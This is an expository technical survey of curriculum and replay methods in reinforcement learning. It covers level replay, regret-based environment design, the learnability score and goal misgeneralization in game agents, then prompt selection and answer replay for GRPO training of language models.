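P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. Suppose three levels, from highest score to lowest, were last played 2, 10 and 28 episodes ago. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the best settings in the main experiments, their probabilities of being sampled are 90%, 3% and 7%. The third level is more likely than the second because its score is older. PER has no term to correct outdated priorities. PLR improved results only when it used both terms.

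PLR also differs from PER by storing only each level's identifier, score and time of last use, rather than a record of past events. To replay a level, the agent plays it again with its current policy. This produces new experience, so PLR works with algorithms that cannot learn from old data. But each replay requires a full episode of interaction, whereas replay in PER requires no new interaction.

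The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels per game and then played unseen ones, with ten runs per method. PLR's average score was 28% higher than uniform sampling's, with significant gains in ten games. One game, BigFish, where PLR nearly tripled the score, accounts for 12 of those 28 percentage points. Teacher-student curriculum learning, which chooses levels by learning progress, gained only 3% on average and did clearly worse than uniform sampling in one game.

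Augmenting the agent's input images improved performance by 30% on its own and by 76% when combined with PLR. Again, a single game, Dodgeball, accounted for 32 of the 76 points.

PLR also moved to harder levels as training went on in two sets of grid puzzles, although it had no information about their difficulty. *Prioritized Level Replay* reports that, on the harder set, an agent trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better on new levels than one trained on levels sampled uniformly from all of the roughly four billion.

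*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) both still choose stored levels by a mixture of score and staleness.

### Minimax regret

PLR's original score has no guarantee that the final policy will cope with every level. Regret provides a basis for one. A policy's regret on a level is

regret = (best achievable return on the level) − (the policy's return)

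A minimax regret policy minimizes its highest regret across all levels. If some policy can solve every solvable level, and successes are worth sufficiently more than failures, a minimax regret policy solves them all too.

The table compares regret with a cruder score, the failure rate. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

| Level | Agent's success rate | Best possible success rate | Regret | Failure rate |
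|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Solvable, but never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Impossible, because walls enclose the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The failure rate does not distinguish an impossible level from one that the agent has yet to learn, so a level designer that minimizes the agent's return will wall off the goal. Regret is zero on an impossible level because no policy could do better. However, calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is rarely known, so practical methods estimate regret instead.

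### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues estimate regret with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks: an adversary that generates levels, a protagonist that is the agent the designer wants, and an antagonist that plays the same levels as the protagonist. Both agents try each level several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

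An impossible level gives the adversary no reward, because both agents fail. If agents get more reward for solving a level quickly, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to design harder levels.

Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no network can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and if the adversary and antagonist cannot gain by changing theirs together. Training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

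In tests of PAIRED, agents navigated mazes while seeing only nearby squares. On two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against an adversary that minimized their return succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomization never succeeded.

PAIRED was less successful in a car-racing game. The adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist, and the tracks became simpler over time. The protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

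### Robust level replay and ACCEL

A designer network is hard to train, and it adapts slowly as the agent changes. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, returned to random levels but changed PLR in two ways. Robust PLR uses new levels only to estimate regret, and the policy learns only from replayed ones. It also replaces the original score with one of two regret estimates:

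- Positive value loss uses PLR's formula but counts only the steps on which the agent did better than it had predicted.
- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts its average value estimate during the episode.

Training on fewer episodes, by skipping those on random levels, can improve the theoretical guarantee. Suppose a share q of training uses the levels with the highest regret and the rest uses random levels. At equilibrium, the worst-case regret exceeds its lowest achievable value by at most 2(1 − q) times the range of possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, q = 0.5 gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. With q = 1, the excess is zero. As with PAIRED, training may not reach an equilibrium, and the proof assumes true regret instead of an estimate.

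In the racing game, robust PLR made half as many policy updates as ordinary PLR but drove significantly better on 20 tracks copied from Formula One. In the mazes, both versions of PLR outperformed PAIRED with less than a tenth of the training steps. Random search was therefore a better source of levels than a trained designer in these environments, but it may rarely find useful levels in more complex environments.

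Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, made the search less random with a method called ACCEL. It makes a few small changes to a level the agent has just replayed, such as adding or removing walls, and stores the edited level if the agent's estimated regret on it is high. This relies on similar levels having similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, repeated edits produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods found. On test mazes, the interquartile mean success rate was close to 100% for ACCEL and below 80% for robust PLR.

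### Where the regret estimates go wrong

Both estimates can be misleading because they depend on the agent's own predictions and past results. Suppose an agent always solves a maze and receives a return of 1, but its value estimates average 0.6 because it sees only a small part of the maze at a time. MaxMC gives this maze a score of 0.4, although the true regret is 0. On a solvable maze that the agent has never solved, the highest return so far is 0. If the agent also predicts 0, MaxMC gives a score of 0, although the true regret is 1.

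*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared MaxMC and positive value loss with learnability in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Across 2,500 levels with evenly spread success rates, MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with how often the agent solved a level. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it also gave high scores to many solved levels.

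As a result, the levels in PLR's buffer were mostly easy. The agent solved them 84–85% of the time on average, and the median level more than 95% of the time. ACCEL's levels were even easier, with an average success rate of 94–97%.

### The learnability score

Rutherford and colleagues propose selecting levels by a learnability score instead:

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. This is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the mean is p. A success lies 1 − p above the mean and occurs with probability p, while a failure lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance from the mean is therefore

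p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p(1 − p)·[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

The score is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It can also be read as p, the chance of a success to learn from, times 1 − p, the room for improvement. Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues earlier proved that, in two simple learning settings, training on the task with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement from the next step.

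Like true regret, the score ignores impossible levels, but computing it doesn't require knowing which levels are impossible. It also ignores solvable levels that the agent has never solved, even though these have the highest regret.

The method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), is simple. For the single robot in JaxNav, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on them without updating it.
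2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 100 with the highest scores.
3. Train on levels drawn uniformly from those 100 for 50 updates, then generate a new set.

The selected levels had an average score of 0.22 and a success rate of 59%. The average score in the PLR and ACCEL buffers was 0.01–0.02, barely higher than for randomly generated levels.

### Testing the worst levels

Researchers usually test these methods on a few hand-designed levels, which may not represent the levels where an agent is most likely to fail. Rutherford and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on each. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst, because some levels look hard only through bad luck in the first runs. The average success rate in the reruns measures how robust the agent is, and varying the share of levels included shows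 how widespread its weaknesses are.

On JaxNav with one robot, all methods did about equally well over the full set of levels, but SFL did better on the worst levels. With four robots in the same space, SFL outperformed the other methods on both random and hand-designed levels. On Minigrid, a set of mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed levels, and SFL again did best on the worst random levels. It also outperformed PLR and domain randomization on a larger benchmark with varied rules and goals.

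In the single-robot test, only one method matched SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. It scored levels by failure rate but sampled only those known to be solvable, so the score was close to true regret. When impossible levels were included, the same score performed poorly because it selected them. This suggests that regret is a good criterion but the usual estimates of it are poor. PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used p(1 − p) instead of MaxMC, which supports this conclusion.

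Excluding levels with a success rate of 0 or 1 explains only part of SFL's advantage, and the shape of the score also matters. Sampling all the remaining levels equally beat PLR and ACCEL on JaxNav, but by less than SFL did. Moving the score's peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly on JaxNav, while moving it to 0.99 gave poor results. A score that favoured the hardest of the remaining levels did about as well as SFL's p(1 − p) on JaxNav but did poorly on the larger benchmark. One that favoured the easiest did much worse on JaxNav but came closest to SFL on the larger benchmark.

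Testing thousands of levels adds little time when a simulator can run them in parallel on a graphics processor. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with ordinary PLR and 84 with robust PLR. The extra episodes would take much longer in a slow simulator or on a real robot.

The score also requires binary outcomes (success or failure) and a deterministic environment. A level whose outcome depended on a coin toss would always have the maximum score, so noise can inflate p(1 − p) as easily as it inflates the size of the TD error.

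### Goal misgeneralization

Rare levels can affect which goal an agent learns as well as how capable it becomes. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn almost the same reward. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will run there skilfully in a new maze and ignore cheese elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

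Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether a regret-based curriculum can prevent goal misgeneralization. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do clearly worse than the best policy for the intended goal. Training penalizes the wrong goal only on these levels.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that fails on all of those but is optimal on the rest has an average return at most 0.01 below the optimum, so training that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the optimum could produce it. If 90% of levels are distinguishing in deployment, and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.8 on each, the policy's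 average return there is more than 0.72 below the optimum. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

The second theorem shows that minimax regret rules this out. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. For example, if a mouse always ran to the corner, the adversary could select mazes with cheese elsewhere until the mouse stopped.

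The guarantee holds only if the training environment can produce the relevant levels and the reward is correct on them. If the agent cannot observe everything that matters, even the best policy may have some regret, which weakens the guarantee.

### Experiments with cheese, keys and chests

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-based environments. In the first, cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was useful. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would waste time collecting extra ones.

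The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL. Each regret-based method used either an estimate of regret (the highest return ever seen on a level minus the latest average) or the exact regret from an algorithm that solved the level.

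Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of all levels in the corner and chest environments, and about 1% in the dish environment. These agents still performed well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the test, so they had learnt the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In the corner environment, every regret-based method learnt the intended goal when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments at every share above zero.

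The curricula worked by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them. An agent that pursued the proxy had high regret on those levels, so they stayed in the buffer and the agent kept training on them.

But the methods failed in several cases:

- **Very rare levels.** Robust PLR can replay only levels that the generator has produced. When distinguishing levels were rare enough, it rarely or never found them. ACCEL in the main tests could copy such levels with small changes but could not create one from an ordinary level. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL learnt the intended goal even when the generator never produced a distinguishing level.
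- **Poor regret estimates.** In the chest environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. An agent seldom achieves a high return by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate understated its regret on exactly the levels that mattered.
- **Blind spots.** Some agents that usually found the cheese still failed when it was in particular positions.

An adversary that minimized the agent's return did not solve the problem either. It filled the buffer with levels on which the agent received no reward, and the agent failed to learn even ordinary levels.

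Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test the learnability score, which might fail to detect the problem. If a mouse always runs to the corner and stays there, its success rate p is 0 when the cheese is elsewhere, so the score p(1 − p) is also 0 even though the true regret is high. SFL could help only if the mouse sometimes reached the cheese by accident.

### When the curriculum misrepresents the real world

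Selecting rare levels more often can also teach an agent the wrong odds. Suppose each level hides a prize behind one of two doors, and the agent cannot see which. In deployment, the prize is behind the left door 80% of the time, so the agent should always choose left.

A regret-based curriculum would discourage an agent from always choosing left. That policy has a regret of 0 when the prize is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, so the curriculum selects levels with the prize on the right. The minimax regret policy is to choose at random, because this limits the regret to 0.5 on every level. It wins only 50% of the time in deployment, compared with 80% for always choosing left. The second theorem's strong guarantee doesn't apply here because the agent cannot observe the whole level.

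*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) introduces the term curriculum-induced covariate shift for this mismatch between training and deployment levels. The shift is a problem when it affects aleatoric parameters, such as the position of the prize, which remain uncertain however much the agent learns. Selecting unusual wall layouts matters less if the agent can see the walls and adapt to them.

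Importance weights are one way to correct this. If the curriculum puts the prize on the right in 60% of levels instead of 20%, updates from those levels should have a weight of 1/3, and updates from the other levels a weight of 2. The advantage of choosing left is then correct again.

The 2022 paper proposes a different correction, SAMPLR. It still selects levels by regret, but it trains the agent on outcomes redrawn from the real distribution of the hidden parameters, given what the agent has observed so far. In the example, choosing left would earn the prize in 80% of training updates, regardless of which levels the curriculum selected. Both corrections require the designer to know how often each hidden condition occurs in deployment.

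Mixing in random levels is simpler and limits the shift if the generator resembles the real world. The best proportion varies between environments. In Rutherford and colleagues' tests, SFL did slightly better on Minigrid when half its training was on random levels, but it did better on JaxNav with more selected levels. Robust PLR doesn't train on random levels, which strengthens its worst-case guarantee but removes this protection against learning the wrong odds.

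## Choosing prompts and replaying answers when training language models by reinforcement

### Learning from a group of answers

Language model training has its own version of game levels that an agent always solves or never solves. Developers improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. A training step goes as follows:

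1. For each prompt in the batch, the current model writes a group of rollouts (complete answers, including the reasoning), often 8 or 16.
2. The program checks each final answer and assigns a reward r.
3. Each rollout gets an advantage, A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. The update makes the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to A.

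If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Generating those rollouts still takes computing time, and generation usually takes more of it than any other part of this kind of training.

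If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts has identical rewards with probability p^G + (1−p)^G.

| Success rate | Groups without a signal, 8 rollouts | Groups without a signal, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help, but doubling the group size doubles the text to generate. In practice, many groups are wasted. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that only 34% of groups contained both correct and wrong answers when they trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and 49% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

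The model also learns more from some groups with mixed rewards than from others. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) show in *Goldilocks RL* that, for a prompt with success rate p, the length of the average gradient is √(p(1−p)) times a second factor, which measures how differently correct and wrong answers change the parameters. The first factor is the square root of the learnability score for game levels, so it also peaks at p = 0.5. The second varies from prompt to prompt, so a prompt with a success rate of one half is not necessarily useful.

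### Discarding, reusing and predicting

The simplest remedy is dynamic sampling, introduced in 2025 by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It generates answers first, then discards groups whose rewards are identical. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) instead returns to prompts that recently produced mixed results. Mahrooghi and colleagues predict which prompts will produce mixed results before generating any answers. McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) do the same in *Manifold Bandits*, with a method called Bayesian Manifold Curriculum (BMC).

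| Method | Score | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Whether the group's rewards differ | All the answers in discarded groups |
| Prompt Replay | Distance of the last success rate from 0.5 | None |
| Goldilocks RL | Predicted standard deviation of the rewards | One GPU in eight |
| BMC | Estimated variance of the rewards, shared between similar prompts | One pass of the model over all prompts, then very little |

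Dynamic sampling fills each batch with groups that have mixed rewards. If 40% of groups are mixed, this takes 2.5 times as many rollouts as usual. McKenzie and colleagues compared the method with uniform sampling on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Dynamic sampling gave the strongest signal per step, but training took much longer. It also did poorly on Chinese-language mathematics, which was rare in the training data. The researchers suspect this happened because the original program fills each batch in order of arrival and skips surplus prompts, which can remove rare types of problem disproportionately.

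*DyJR* (2026), a paper on replay, compares DAPO with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. DAPO averaged 30.8% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO 29.8%. This is weak evidence about dynamic sampling, because DAPO also makes other changes to GRPO and had only one run.

After each step, Prompt Replay stores the prompts with success rates between 0.25 and 0.75. Up to three quarters of the next batches come from this store, starting with the prompts closest to 0.5. A prompt must wait 10 steps before each reuse and can be reused at most 15 times. Like prioritized level replay, the method stores only the tasks, not past attempts at them, so the current model writes new answers to each reused prompt.

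Baroian and Berger tested it on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first but levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three experiments, they ran ordinary training for longer, and it levelled off about two points higher. They suspect that their settings reused too few prompts too often. The time saved also depended on the hardware. In one experiment, they had to double the number of GPUs that generated answers. Those GPUs then stood partly idle, so generating fewer useless answers no longer made training faster.

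Goldilocks RL uses a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, the selector, to predict the standard deviation of the rewards for each question. For each place in the batch, the selector scores eight random questions, and the main model trains on the one with the highest score. One time in five, the method picks a question at random instead, so that the selector also gets feedback on questions it may have underrated. The selector keeps learning from the latest results, and because it reads the text of the questions, it can score ones that the main model has never tried.

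This matters with the OpenMathReasoning dataset because it has over three million problems, so a model rarely trains on the same one twice. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems from that dataset. Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL), an earlier method, predicts each question's success rate and picks questions near a target rate. The last column shows how many fewer steps Goldilocks needed to match the final accuracy of uniform sampling.

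| Model | Uniform | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

The comparison is fair on hardware, because every method had eight GPUs and Goldilocks used one of its eight for the selector. In four repeated runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average gain was 4.1 points, far more than the variation between runs.

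PCL's weaker results show why the choice of prediction target matters. Suppose that, given the available information, the model is equally likely to always solve a question or always fail it. The expected success rate is then 0.5, so PCL selects the question, even though all rewards in the group will be identical. The expected standard deviation is 0, so Goldilocks avoids the question. In the 7-billion-parameter run, PCL kept the average reward closer to 0.5 but produced more groups without a signal than Goldilocks.

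On Polaris, a dataset of about 50,000 problems, the gains over uniform sampling were smaller for four of the five models, at 0.3 to 2.3 points. The gain for Phi-4-mini was 4.5 points. MoPPS, a rival method that records the model's past success on each question, beat Goldilocks by three points with Qwen2.5-7B. Such records are more useful in a small dataset because the model sees each question more often.

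BMC, by McKenzie and colleagues, combines both kinds of information. It arranges prompts in a tree by how similar the model's internal representations of them are. To choose each prompt in a batch, it starts at the top of the tree and, at each fork, draws a random value from its current estimate for each branch and follows the branch with the highest value. The model's result on the chosen prompt updates the estimates for that prompt and every branch above it, so a success on one geometry problem changes the chance of trying another.

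The estimates must keep up with a changing model, so a surprising result reduces the influence of earlier ones. In a simplified version of the formula, the old estimate has a weight of λ·e^(−s²), where s is the prediction error in standard deviations, and the new result has a weight of 1. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and λ = 4. A result of 0.9 gives s = 1 and moves the estimate only to 0.84. A result of 0.5 gives s = −3, which reduces the old weight almost to zero and moves the estimate to 0.5.

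BMC raised the share of sampled prompts with mixed rewards by roughly 40% compared with uniform sampling, and accuracy on the training problems rose faster with almost no change in the time per step. But no method was best on every held-out benchmark. BMC did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and less well on several mathematics tests, while uniform sampling was competitive on some of them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that BMC taught skills that the benchmarks hardly measure. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that a stronger training signal does not always produce a better model.

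### Hard prompts or intermediate ones?

All four methods favour prompts with intermediate success rates, but Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue for favouring harder prompts. They sample prompts uniformly and change each prompt's weight in the update, which on average has the same effect as changing how often it is sampled. The developers of Kimi k1.5 had already sampled prompts in proportion to the failure rate, 1 − p.

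The table shows how much weight several rules give to the difference between the average gradients of correct and wrong answers. RLOO is related to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation. The last three rules come from Heckel and colleagues.

| Rule | Weight | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | p(1−p) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
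| Plateau-R | 0.5 below p = 0.5, then as GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Sqrt-R | √(1−p) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Linear-R | 1−p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The new rules also use groups in which every answer is wrong. Linear-R, for example, gives each wrong answer an advantage of −1, so the update makes them all less likely and shifts probability to answers the model has not sampled. These updates help slightly if the model can occasionally solve the prompt, but if it never can, they cancel out on average and only add noise.

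Heckel and colleagues first trained models that started with almost no ability at the task. Qwen2.5-3B began with a 2.5% success rate on arithmetic puzzles. Its success rate rose to about 74% under all the rules, then levelled off under GRPO and RLOO but continued to about 80% under the new rules. When GRPO levelled off, many puzzles still had low success rates, and GRPO gave them little weight. Ignoring groups with only wrong answers made Plateau-R less stable and less accurate on the puzzles. On grade-school mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B started at 1.3%, Plateau-R was only slightly better than GRPO, and the researchers had to ignore the all-wrong groups for the first 50 to 100 steps because they would have dominated the updates.

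The advantage disappeared with two models that had already learnt how to reason by training on worked solutions. On the MATH benchmark, training with each rule ended in a success rate between 53% and 56%. Few prompts with very low but nonzero success rates remained late in training, so the rules differed little in practice.

Their theory attributes the difference to what the developer wants to minimize. In a simplified model, a prompt's success rate p rises at a speed proportional to p(1−p)·w(p), where w multiplies the ordinary gradient and has a fixed total over all success rates. Training needs the fewest updates when p(1−p)·w² is the same at every success rate, because shifting weight from one rate to another then no longer helps. This gives w = 1/√(p(1−p)), up to a constant, which is GRPO's rule.

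But a model that solves a prompt with probability p needs 1/p rollouts on average to find one correct answer, which is 20 at p = 0.05 and two at p = 0.5. If each update takes 1/p rollouts instead of one, the same calculation gives w = 1/(p√(1−p)), which is Sqrt-R. It is then worth moving quickly through the low success rates, because each update there takes many rollouts.

The theory models one prompt at a time, so it ignores that selection methods can postpone a hard prompt until practice on other prompts has made it easier. Selection also happens before answers are generated, while weighting happens afterward. A prompt with p = 0.05 is a poor choice for selection, because a group of eight answers will probably give GRPO no training signal. But once the compute has been spent, a rare correct answer is valuable. A developer could therefore generate answers mostly for intermediate prompts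 and still give extra weight to rare successes on hard ones. The Goldilocks results support generating mostly for intermediate prompts, since selection saved far more steps for the weakest model, OLMo2-1B, than for any other model on the same dataset.

### Why old answers go stale

GRPO normally uses each rollout for one update and then discards it, which is especially wasteful when a rollout involves more than writing text. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a model that learns to answer questions with a search engine. With 128 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and up to 5 searches per rollout, one batch can require 5,120 searches.

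Replaying a language model's old answers is harder than replaying a game-playing agent's transitions. DQN can learn from half-million-step-old data because its target does not depend on which policy chose the action, whereas GRPO's update assumes that the current model generated the answers. An importance weight can correct for the difference by multiplying each update by the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. But small changes in token probabilities compound over a long answer. If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer becomes 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely.

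When a few answers have huge weights and the rest have almost none, most of the stored data contributes little. The paper shows that n stored answers are worth at most n·e^(−D) new ones, where D is the KL divergence between the current model and the old one. At D = 2, a thousand old answers are worth at most about 135 new ones.

The scores also become outdated. Prioritized experience replay (PER) can update a priority at each replay, but an advantage in GRPO depends on the other answers in the group, so updating it would mean generating the whole group again.

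### Priorities that decay with age

The method in the freshness paper, FreshPER, multiplies the priority by a factor that shrinks with age:

priority = (|r| + ε)·e^(−age/τ)

Age is the number of training steps since the model produced the rollout, and τ is usually 500, so a rollout's priority halves about every 350 steps. FreshPER then applies PER's sampling rule. If the buffer contains a new rollout with a reward of 1 and a 1,000-step-old one with a reward of 3, PER without the age factor would draw the old one 66% of the time. The age factor lowers the old rollout's priority to 0.41 and its chance of being drawn to 37%.

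After each ordinary update on new rollouts, the program makes two more updates on batches from the buffer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with REINFORCE++, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The table gives the highest score each method reached during training.

| Task | Parameters | No replay | PER | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a search engine | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
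| AIME competition mathematics | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban box puzzle, simple (−1 to 3) | 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban, hard | 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| FrozenLake navigation, text | 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, images | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

PER without the age factor did worse than no replay on every task. This comparison is unfair to the original method, because the priority here is the size of the reward, which does not fall after a replay as a TD error usually does. Only the age factor can stop an old rollout with a large reward from being replayed repeatedly.

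The gains are large on the search task, simple Sokoban and the image version of FrozenLake. On the text version and the geometry questions they are at most 0.01, which is too small to establish from the highest point of a noisy curve. Replay did not help on two easy tasks, including grade-school mathematics that the model already solved more than 93% of the time. The best decay rate also depends on the task. On simple Sokoban, the best score fell from 2.30 with τ = 500 to 1.50 with τ = 1,000 and −0.90 with τ = 1,500. On text FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 worked best.

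### Replaying rare successes

Yoo and colleagues control staleness with two stricter rules. They delete every rollout older than 10 training steps, and keep all the new rollouts in each batch and add half as many old ones. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a typical batch had about 1,000 new rollouts with a nonzero advantage and 500 replayed ones.

Each rollout's priority is the size of its advantage, |A|. In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. In a group with four of each, all the advantages are +1 or −1. The method therefore favours rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. It draws rollouts in proportion to √|A|, so the single correct answer is 2.6 times as likely to be replayed as any one of the seven wrong ones. It does not use PER's importance weights, because they would cancel this emphasis.

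The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs. The simple replay method draws uniformly from one pool of new and old groups and also uses the 10-step limit.

| Qwen3 base model | GRPO | Simple replay | Advantage-prioritized replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.2 ± 0.2 | 11.3 ± 0.2 | 11.8 ± 0.3 |
| 1.7B | 15.9 ± 0.1 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 16.5 ± 0.2 |
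| 4B | 27.8 ± 1.0 | 26.9 ± 1.7 | 29.4 ± 2.3 |

The gain is largest at 4 billion parameters, but results also vary most at that size, and three runs are too few to rule out chance. Replaying rollouts also adds training computation. When both methods used the same amount, the lead on four competition benchmarks was only 0.75 points. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain.

In single-run tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising the age limit from 10 to 60 steps lowered accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%, below the 15.8% of GRPO without replay. Drawing individual rollouts uniformly instead of by priority gave 16.2%, which suggests that about half of the small gain over GRPO comes from replaying recent rollouts with a nonzero advantage, and the rest from the priority. Mixing new and old rollouts in one pool reduced accuracy most in the largest model, which scored 23.5%,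 compared with 26.7% for GRPO in that test.

Yoo and colleagues did not compare their method with dynamic sampling. Both put more useful rollouts in each batch, but dynamic sampling requires extra generation and replay requires extra training, so a fair test would have to give both the same total computation.

### Lost diversity and DyJR

Reinforcing correct answers can leave a model with only one way of solving each problem, and no alternative when that way fails. *DyJR* measured this with 50 mathematics problems and 16 solutions to each. Another language model grouped the solutions by strategy, ignoring differences in wording or arithmetic. Qwen3-4B used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems before GRPO and on 12% after. These figures include coherent strategies that led to wrong answers, so some of the lost variety may have been worthless.

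Replaying successful answers could make the problem worse by reinforcing the same solutions again. DyJR therefore uses them differently. It stores some of the correct answers from the last eight steps and adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for them change. For each token, let u be its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The penalty is

f(u) = u·ln u − (u + 1)·ln((u + 1)/2)

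This is zero at u = 1, 0.08 when the probability has halved and 0.43 when it has fallen to a tenth. It never exceeds 0.69 for a falling probability, so the model can still abandon an old solution if the reward for doing so is large enough. The name comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and from which the researchers derived the formula.

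The buffer takes in up to 20% of the answers in each batch for the first 20 steps and then 5%, because the model's answers become uniform very early in training. Starting at 5% instead lowered the final accuracy from 34.1% to 31.3%.

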